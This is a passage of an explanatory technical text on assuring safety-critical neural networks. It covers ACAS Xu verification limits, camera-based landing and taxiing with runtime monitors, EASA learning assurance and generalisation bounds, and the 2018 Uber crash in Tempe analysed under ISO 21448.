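Even a network that matched the table perfectly would reproduce any bad advice caused by the table's design. Perotto (2024), in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, criticises that design for forcing continuous measurements onto an artificial grid and for considering only one intruder at a time.

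### What the proofs leave out

Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a network, with one set of inputs and one piece of advice. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran checked this closed loop of advice and movement for the prototype networks under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate and ideal turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

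The researchers started from the collisions, which they defined as all situations in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, with no vertical separation. They divided these situations into about 1.27 million small sets. From each set they worked backwards one second at a time, looking for earlier situations in which the network's advice would have led there. They rounded the inputs to a grid before running the network so they could try every possible rounded input. Whenever a chain of these situations led back to two aircraft outside the system's range, they replayed it with the original networks, without rounding the inputs.

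The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one, a slow ownship could not avoid a fast intruder, even though the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range. In a second, more worrying case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction of the intruder jumped from −180° to +180°. These angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

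Bak and Tran then narrowed the conditions to an ownship speed of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and proved in 32 minutes that the version with rounded inputs never leads to a collision. At 964 feet per second, they found a case in which the original networks led to a collision. The proof assumes ideal conditions, covers less than a fifth of the speed range in which the system is supposed to work, and applies only to the version with rounded inputs.

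Random simulation would have underestimated the highest ownship speed at which a collision can occur. In 150 million simulated encounters at constant height difference, no ownship faster than 452 feet per second collided, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, later introduced a method for proving closed-loop safety over unlimited time.

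A proof about how the network behaves at the true distance and speed doesn't cover cases where the sensors measure them wrongly. ACAS Xu allows for uncertainty by averaging the network's scores over several possible positions of the intruder, then adjusts the scores further before choosing its advice. That advice can therefore differ from the result of a single run of the network, so a property proved for a single run may not hold for the advice.

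Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues regularly checked the accumulated error and rebuilt the equations when it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. The remaining error is probably harmless, though people could have thought the same of the Patriot's rounding error.

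In property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn of 3° per second would move the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The property is a sensible check that the network has no absurd gap there, but satisfying it would not prevent a collision. A more useful property would require the correct turn while there is still time to complete it, and people who understand the aircraft have to work out what that property should be.

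### Larger networks and camera images

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest among seven of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs, and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose. The test problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, along with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers, roughly ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images.

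Such sizes suggest that the tools can prove more than they can. A typical problem in the contest takes one picture and a small number ε, and requires a proof that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than ε. Tools can attempt this on a large network because the region around one picture is tiny. Even so, they don't always finish within the time limit, and a tool loses 150 points for a wrong result and gains only 10 for a right one. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. NNV, one of the competing tools, has an option that works better on large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

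Camera images cause two problems, and the first is the number of possible inputs. Bak and Tran could try every rounded input because only a few quantities describe an encounter. A 28-by-28-pixel image in pure black and white has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶, and a one-megapixel colour camera produces three million numbers per image.

Faster computers and better algorithms may reduce that difficulty, but they don't provide a written definition of a pedestrian to replace the inequalities. Engineers can still prove that slight changes to a particular photograph won't change a network's answer, but a pedestrian who takes one step forward changes many of the pixels by far more than that.

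## Neural networks that land and taxi aircraft by camera

A pilot on a clear day can judge an approach by eye, because the runway's outline changes shape as the aircraft drifts high, low or to one side. Vision-based landing systems do this with a camera and a computer. A neural network finds the runway in each image, and the computer then uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position. A similar network can keep an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis.

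Engineers can still write down part of the envelope as numbers. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use these ranges for a landing:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical angle of the path | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Sideways angle of the path | −4° to 4° |
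| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The rest of their operational design domain (ODD) is described in words. The runway must have distinctive markings, nothing may hide any part of it, and there must be clear daylight with no fog or rain. A computer can compare six measurements with a table, as it can for ACAS Xu. But to check that nothing hides the runway, it would have to find the runway in the image, which is the task the network is meant to do.

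### EASA's learning assurance

Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, developers must show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a talk by an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, explains why this approach fails for neural networks. A network's code has no written requirements behind it. Developers also normally check that their tests have exercised every part of a program, but a single test image exercises nearly all of a network's code while providing almost no evidence that the network works correctly.

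EASA's substitute is learning assurance, a set of checks meant to find and correct errors in how developers collect data and train a network. EASA worked it out in two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. The first project, in 2019 and 2020, used landing guidance as its example, and the second used a system that spots other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the process as W-shaped, because it adds stages for data and training to the V-shaped diagram that engineers use for conventional systems. In order, the developers:

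1. **Describe the whole system:** what it is for, who uses it and in what conditions it operates.
2. **Derive the ODD of the learned part.** They trace its parameters back to the system's conditions where they can, and add details that matter to a camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur. This ODD may be narrower than the system's.
3. **Collect and label data** to match that ODD, in separate sets for training, validation and testing.
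4. **Prepare the training.** They choose the measure of success, the candidate designs and the computers.
5. **Train the candidates**, compare them on the validation set and choose one.
6. **Verify the result** on the test set, and pass the failures they find to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft.
7. **Convert the network** to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one they trained it on.
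8. **Verify the converted network**, including its running time, its memory use and whether it is still as accurate as before.
9. **Check the data again, independently**, to confirm that they used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

The usual tests of the whole system follow. Most of these steps are careful record-keeping, which would have helped with Ariane 5, where nobody checked the old assumptions against the new trajectory. The hard parts are deciding whether the data are good enough in step 3 and what a test score proves in step 6.

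### Complete and representative data

Data are complete if they cover the whole ODD, and representative if conditions appear in about the same proportions as in use. Completeness is hard to reach even for the six numbers in the landing table. If engineers divide each range into five bands, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Dario and colleagues trained their network on 6,410 images, so at least 9,215 combinations had no image at all. The season, the sun's position and the colour of the surrounding fields add still more combinations. In practice, developers have to settle for covering each range separately, plus the combinations they think matter.

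The images came from LARD, a public collection of synthetic runway views made with Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues kept only the 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (64%) that were within the ranges in the landing table. They split these by runway, with 22 runways in the training set and five others in the validation set, because images of one runway are so alike that a random split of the images would have tested the network on scenes it had practically seen. For the same reason, the 6,410 images in the training set are, for some purposes, closer to 22 examples.

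Developers use synthetic images because flight tests are expensive and photographing a dangerous approach would require flying one. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues) cites research in which networks trained only on synthetic images did worse on real images than networks trained on real ones. Training on synthetic images first and then on real ones worked best.

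A recording error can also make a data point from outside the ODD appear to be inside it. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a data point at 20,000 feet, outside the permitted altitudes, that is recorded as 2,000 feet. A range check will pass it because the recorded altitude is permitted.

A low overall failure rate can also mask conditions in which a network often fails. Suppose a network fails on 1% of images in clear air and 30% in haze, and haze makes up 5% of the test set. Its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%, far below its 30% failure rate in haze. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore divide an ODD into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and estimate each one separately. Testing this on a detector for road scenes revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that the overall rate had masked.

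### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A generalisation bound is a formula that turns an error rate on known examples into a limit on the error rate for new ones. The simplest kind uses a test set that played no part in training. If a network gets a share ê of *n* independent test images wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate *e* satisfies

e ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Dario and colleagues' network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is 0.026, so the true error rate is at most 22.8%. This calculation treats the images as independent, but they show only 79 runways. If each runway counts as one independent example, the margin grows from 2.6 to 13.8 percentage points and the limit rises to 34%.

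The formula also assumes that developers chose the network before seeing the test results. If they try 20 networks on the test set and keep the best, they must replace 1/δ with 20/δ, which raises the margin for 2,212 independent images from 2.6 to 3.7 points. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set will invalidate the guarantee unless developers control for it carefully.

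Developers would prefer a bound they could compute from the training data alone, since they could then spend all their images on training. Such a bound has to hold for every network that training might have produced, because the training data influenced the choice. If there are *H* possible networks, the formula becomes

e ≤ ê + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where ê is now the error rate on the training images. Take a small network with a million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each. It has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so ln *H* is about 22.2 million. With 6,410 training images, the second term is 41.6. The bound therefore guarantees that the error rate is no more than 4,160 percentage points above the training error, which is true of any network, including one that is always wrong. Getting the margin down to one percentage point would take about 110 billion independent images. Mathematicians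 have much less wasteful bounds than this one, but large networks make it hard to get a limit that is both valid and small enough to be useful.

Even a tight bound applies only to average performance on images from the same distribution as the examples. A network with a 1% error rate could still fail on every evening approach to one particular airport. The bound also gives no guarantee if the distribution shifts, so Cima and colleagues require a check that inputs still fit the expected distribution before making any promise about performance.

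### Three kinds of runtime monitor

Dario and colleagues sort runtime monitors by what they check:

- **Operating conditions.** The monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude, measured by other sensors, with the ranges in the ODD.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.
- **Signs of an error.** The monitor looks at the network's internal values or its output, for example a runway that jumps across the picture from one image to the next.

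Engineers can verify the operating-conditions monitor like any other software. The other two usually have to learn from data what counts as normal.

To detect unfamiliar images, Dario and colleagues reduced each image to four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of each number over the training images and marked off the extreme ends, for example the outermost 1%. In use, the monitor calculates the same four numbers for each new image and rejects the image if any number falls in a marked-off end. With a 1% cut-off, it would reject up to 4% of familiar images, because each of the four checks rejects about 1%.

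They used a method called box abstraction to look for signs of an error. They ran the network on the training images and, for each correct detection, recorded the values in the last layer before the output. They then grouped similar records and defined a box around each group by the smallest and largest value in each position. The monitor rejects a detection whose values lie outside every box. For example, if each record had two values, and one group ranged from 4 to 6 in the first and from 1 to 3 in the second, its box would contain (5, 2) but not (5, 7).

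An older method uses the network's own confidence. A classifier that chooses between two answers gives each a score, say *a* and *b*, and converts them to a confidence in the first answer:

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With scores of 7 for "runway" and 2 for "no runway", the confidence is 99.3%. The monitor rejects answers whose confidence is below some threshold. But the formula only compares the two scores with each other, so a motorway unlike anything in the training data can also get 99.3%. Forsberg and colleagues cite a comparison in which every other method of estimating uncertainty did better than this one, though the more conservative methods also rejected more correct answers.

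### The 2026 landing study

Dario and colleagues tried the monitors on YOLOv5-n, a small version of a popular object detector that they trained to draw a box around the runway. They counted a box as wrong unless its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together, so even a box of the right size was wrong if it was shifted by 18% of its width. The 20.2% of images with errors therefore include many where the network found the runway but placed the box too inaccurately.

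They applied the monitors one after another, and an image had to pass all of them. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all 2,212 test images. The last column is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
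| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Signs of an error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Conditions and signs of an error | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement each other. But with all three running, the system discards 41% of its images, and the error rate among those it still trusts is 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% it would have if it trusted every image.

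The monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected 19.1% of the images. It caught 4.1 percentage points' worth of errors, compared with about 3.9 if the same number of images had been rejected at random. The monitor for signs of an error caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

The operating-conditions monitor is supposed to reject an image from outside the landing ranges even if the network gets it right, because the evidence doesn't cover that case. Dario and colleagues also chose simple image statistics to illustrate the principle. They still conclude that the monitors currently reject too much for a safety-critical system.

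### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs did poorly because they assess only the image, while errors depend on what the network does with it. Networks often handle unfamiliar images correctly, and they also make mistakes on familiar ones.

A second experiment shows both cases. Dario and colleagues added artificial brightness, fog, noise and two types of blur to the test images, each at three strengths. They left the recorded positions and attitudes unchanged, so the operating-conditions monitor could not have detected these changes.

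- In the thickest fog, the network was still right on 70.7% of images. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected nearly all of them, including 66.6 of those 70.7 points.
- With a medium "frosted" blur, as if through frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images. The same monitor caught only 6.0 points of this, presumably because the blur had little effect on its four statistics.
- With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs caught every error. The monitor for signs of an error caught 4.7 points and missed the other 76.9.

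The noise result suggests a weakness in monitors that depend on the network's internal values, because whatever disturbs the network may also disturb the monitor. Dario and colleagues propose filtering out plainly abnormal images first and leaving finer judgements to the monitor that looks for signs of an error. This seems sensible, though both monitors missed the frosted blur most of the time.

The errors that matter most also change during the approach. Forsberg and colleagues point out that far from the airport, a system must above all not mistake a motorway for a runway. Close to the ground, it must detect any obstacle, but it hardly matters whether it labels a fire engine correctly. A single threshold is unlikely to suit both stages.

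### False alarms during an approach

At one image a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 5% of images raises 60 × 0.05 = 3 false alarms a minute. An aircraft flying at 120 knots takes about 88 seconds to cover the distances in the landing table, so the monitor would raise an average of 4.4 false alarms per approach. If the alarms are independent, the chance of an approach with no false alarms is 0.95⁸⁸, or about 1%. In the landing study, the monitors for unfamiliar inputs and for signs of an error together wrongly rejected 20.2% of images, which would be about 12 false alarms a minute at the same image rate.

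Acting only after three rejections in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay a genuine alarm by two seconds, in which the aircraft flies more than 120 metres. If the alarms were independent, three in a row would occur by mistake in only about 1% of approaches. Independence is as doubtful here as it was for the pedestrian detector, since a patch of glare can last for several images.

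Engineers can adjust the rejection threshold, but with a given monitor, reducing false alarms means missing more errors. How many false alarms they can tolerate depends on what happens after each one. Three a minute may be harmless if the system just ignores one image and uses the next, but that rate would make the system useless if each alarm made the pilot abandon the landing.

### Switching to a simpler controller

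Runtime assurance lets engineers use a network that nobody can fully verify. They pair it with a simpler controller that they can verify, and a monitor switches to that controller when the network is about to do something unsafe. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but the rest of the system should prevent harm. ASTM, another standards organisation, published a version of this approach for unmanned aircraft as F3269-17.

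Cofer's team built such a system around Boeing's experimental network for taxiing by camera. This line of research is generally known as TaxiNet. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and steers accordingly. Several monitors make their own estimates:

- One adds up the sideways movement measured by GPS. This is normally the preferred estimate.
- One looks for the centreline in the camera image with conventional edge detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS estimate.
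- One adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors when neither of the others is available.
- One checks whether the image resembles the network's training data. The system uses it to decide when the network may resume after an intervention.

A selector picks the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Cofer's team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that the components follow them. Such proofs are feasible because both components, unlike the network, work with only a few numbers.

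The switch must happen early enough, which a simple calculation can check. Suppose an aircraft is *y* metres from the centreline and heading away from it at an angle θ with speed *v*. The monitor needs *t* seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by *a* metres per second every second. If the aircraft keeps its heading, it stops at a distance from the centreline of

y + v sin θ × (t + v / 2a)

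If an aircraft is *y* = 3 m from the centreline, heading θ = 5° away from it, and brakes at *a* = 1 m/s² after a delay of *t* = 1 s, it stops 8.2 metres from the centreline when travelling at 10 m/s. If the limit is 8 metres, a monitor that triggers braking at this moment is too late, even though the aircraft is still 5 metres inside the limit. At 5 m/s, the aircraft would stop 4.5 metres from the centreline. The "slow" command is therefore useful because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover before the aircraft has to stop on the runway.

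Even a well-timed monitor can fail if it shares the network's weaknesses. Shadows on the tarmac don't affect GPS, but the edge detector also uses a camera image, so low sun could cause errors in both the detector and the network. The simpler controller must also be able to recover the aircraft from any state in which it may take over. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. And if GPS can locate the centreline well enough to check the network, the aircraft might not need the network at all. The best answer is probably that the check only has to keep the aircraft on the tarmac, so it can be less precise than the network's steering.

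To test the system, Cofer's team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The monitors kept the aircraft safe by slowing it and, if necessary, stopping it. The team chose these few runs and introduced the defect itself, so the results are good evidence that the mechanism works but don't show how often it would fail.

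Unlike a taxiing aircraft, which can usually stop, an aircraft on final approach has to keep flying. Its fallback is to hand over to a pilot or another navigation system, or to climb away and try again (go around), and each option needs time and height. Cofer lists the decision to land or go around as a further problem to solve.

### The rules in late 2026

Cameras and neural networks have advanced faster than the means of approving them. In February 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* noted that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. That September, an EASA overview for a conference of aviation authorities described help for flight crews as an area where people are exploring AI, and mentioned no certified system (EASA, 2026). No authority appears to have certified a neural network to land or taxi an airliner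 by camera yet.

EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, and opened them to comment for three months. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, a second proposal in 2026 was to apply this framework to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its guidance for developers. The second issue, from 2024, covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them under their supervision. Advanced automation, which involves little or no human intervention, is a separate level.

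The common technical standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, describes how to develop and approve aircraft systems that contain machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, gives a target of June 2027 for supporting information.

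In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing approval methods and doesn't approve any system. The FAA had already tested EASA's W-shaped process on Daedalean's camera system for landing guidance, in a project that included flight tests and led to a 2022 report. Daedalean describes the system's role in that project as a backup for other navigation systems, chosen as a low-risk first use.

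### Which uses are worth the effort

Forsberg and colleagues, who include engineers at the aircraft maker Saab, think developers should consider only the most valuable uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. They had sketched a camera-guided approach system and built a small part of it. They expected it to be extremely difficult to define what the network should do and to design monitors that make the system fail safely.

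They wrote this in 2020, when EASA and Daedalean were finishing their first project. Learning assurance has since given developers much clearer steps for handling the first difficulty. The 2026 landing study suggests that the second is still about as hard as they feared, at least with simple monitors.

EASA sees more benefit, and argues that some uses of AI reduce risks that conventional methods can't. It also wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. A camera system that gives pilots a second estimate of their position can be wrong fairly often without endangering anyone, provided that they have another source and use it. One that lands the aircraft alone would need far better monitors than those in the landing study, and would add little at an airport with a working radio landing system. The case is strongest for places and emergencies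 where there would otherwise be no guidance, but developers would still have to show that a position that might be wrong is better than none.

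## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

A car has an easier fallback than an aircraft on final approach, because it can usually stop. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, failed to stop for a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road and killed her. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. The system did all the driving along a mapped route while an Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

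### From detection to impact

The car carried cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software combined their data to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path. This is what it recorded about the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
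| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency but withholds braking |
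| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gently |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when the radar first detected the woman and at 39 mph when it hit her. Almost all of that slowing was for a planned right turn at the next junction.

### How the system lost her track

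The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict from a person's speed that they would cross if it kept labelling them a pedestrian, but it never gave the woman that label.

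Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated her as a new, motionless object. If the label then lasted for a moment, the software predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Neither prediction included her sideways movement into the car's path.

The system could have predicted the collision from the positions it discarded. The woman was about 3 metres from the median when the radar detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she was about 6 metres from it, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that pace she would enter the car's lane, another 4.1 metres away, after 2.3 seconds and leave it after 4.6. The car would arrive after 3.9 seconds, while she was still in the lane. The car was then 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, so it could have stopped in time by braking at 20² / (2 ×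 74) = 2.7 m/s², well under half the maximum braking Uber allowed the system.

### The one-second delay and Volvo's brakes

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then withheld braking for one second to allow time for the software to check the hazard and look for another path, or for the operator to take over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

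The operator received no alert during that second. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

The limit on how quickly braking could build up probably mattered more than the delay, though the delay looks like the worse choice. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At 5 m/s² per second, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², so even without the delay the car would have hit the woman at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which cuts the build-up to 0.35 seconds and would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

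The XC90 also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With Volvo's pedestrian braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Uber's car had been travelling just above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the braking was designed to work. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the crash at the same speed on a closed course, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal. The braking system, which Uber had switched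 off, would probably have saved the woman's life.

### Perception or hand-written rules

The NTSB doesn't identify which parts of Uber's system were neural networks. The part that labelled objects is the most likely to have been one, and it clearly failed. If the software had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it could have projected her path from her speed. The NTSB is inconsistent on whether the lack of a crosswalk contributed to the wrong labels or only to the wrong predicted path.

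Still, unstable labels are a normal fault in this kind of system and needn't be dangerous, since a car should avoid a pedestrian even if it labels her as a bicycle. The changing labels became deadly because a rule erased an object's track each time its label changed. People had chosen that rule, as well as the rules that treated "other" objects as stationary, assigned no goal to people crossing away from a crosswalk, and limited braking. A reviewer could have found all of these rules without understanding how the network worked. In this respect the crash resembles Ariane 5, where designers had also programmed the wrong response to an error that the computer detected.

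Uber reran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. The new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The rerun doesn't show how much of the improvement came from perception and how much from design, because Uber had also changed how the software predicted paths and, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, had made other changes too. The engineers also already knew the case they were testing. A run with the old labels and the new rules would have been more informative. Judging by the calculation above, the car would probably have avoided the crash in that run, which suggests that the rules were mostly to blame.

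### A gap inside the declared conditions

Uber had set limits on where and when the system could drive in Tempe, and the car was within all of them.

| Condition | Uber's limit | At the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Route | mapped routes only | second lap of a mapped 11.2-mile loop |
| Speed | up to 45 mph | 39 to 45 mph |
| Road type | urban and rural roads, no highways | urban road |
| Light | any | night, with street lighting |
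| Weather | no heavy rain or snow | dry |
| Road surface | dry or wet, no accumulated snow | dry |

The software prevented anyone from engaging the system away from a mapped route, and the operator was responsible for the weather limits. Both safeguards worked, but neither could help because the list of limits did not cover how other people used the road.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The median next to the crash site had signs telling people not to cross there and a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres away. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this with motorised dummies, but its software did not account for it.

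Kaakai and colleagues call this kind of unnoticed gap novelty. A longer list of conditions would have helped only by drawing attention to the problem, because a developer can't keep pedestrians from crossing a city street the way an airline can keep a component off cargo aircraft. The system has to cope with pedestrians itself or drive slowly enough for someone else to do so.

### ISO 21448 and its four classes of scenario

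Nothing in Uber's system had broken, and it reported no sensor or system failure. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with faults, so it doesn't cover a system that works as designed but was designed badly. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because the specification is incomplete or a component doesn't perform well enough. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, such a weakness may cause dangerous behaviour only in particular circumstances, which the standard calls a triggering condition. In Tempe the weakness was the rule that erased the track, and the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road, whom the system couldn't label consistently.

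The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. These examples are invented, except for the last:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car ahead slows down, and the system slows down too. | In a test, a child runs out from behind a bus and the car stops too late. |
| **Unknown** | A sofa lies in the road. Nobody planned for this, but the car stops. | A woman walks a bicycle across the road, and each new label erases her track. |

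Developers are supposed to shrink the hazardous classes, especially the unknown one, in a repeated process:

1. They analyse the design for weaknesses and triggering conditions, and evaluate the risk of each hazardous scenario they find.
2. They reduce that risk by changing the system, restricting where or how fast it drives, or handing control to someone else.
3. They look for scenarios they have missed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists exploration on real roads and long-term fleet tests among the recommended methods. Each discovery moves a scenario from unknown to known, and they return to step 2.
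4. They stop when the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that they must demonstrate this with statistical testing.

The fourth step is the hardest because nobody can count unknown scenarios. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the standard also doesn't define "hazardous behaviour", on which the classes depend. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that the standard is vague about how to turn a risk limit for the whole vehicle into a requirement for one component, such as a pedestrian detector.

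Tempe also shows that a "known" scenario may be only partly understood. Uber's trainers knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, but apparently nobody had worked out what the software would do if its labels for an object kept changing. If Uber had used the process, the first step could have exposed this without any driving. Someone would have had to ask how the car responds to a person crossing mid-block, and the answer was in the design.

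ISO published a first version of the standard in January 2019, after the crash, and the current one in June 2022. The current version covers systems in series-production vehicles, so it wouldn't strictly have applied to a prototype. Developers do much of the searching in step 3 with prototypes. On public roads, other people may be present when an unknown hazard appears, and Uber relied on its operator to protect them.

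### The human operator

Uber required the operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. A second employee had done the recording until autumn 2017, when Uber moved to one person per car, which let it run more cars.

On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Investigators found that the street was much better lit than it seems in the car's video, where the pedestrian appears only 2 seconds before the collision. They concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react in time.

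The NTSB calls this automation complacency. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. The operator had completed the loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Customers over-rely on driver assistance such as Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise in much the same way, but Uber had trained this operator for three weeks and was paying her to watch.

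Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and fired nine of them. Finding so many violations in so few checks should have suggested that the rule wasn't working. Yet Uber's emergency design relied on the operator during the one second when the car neither braked nor sounded an alarm.

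### The company and the state

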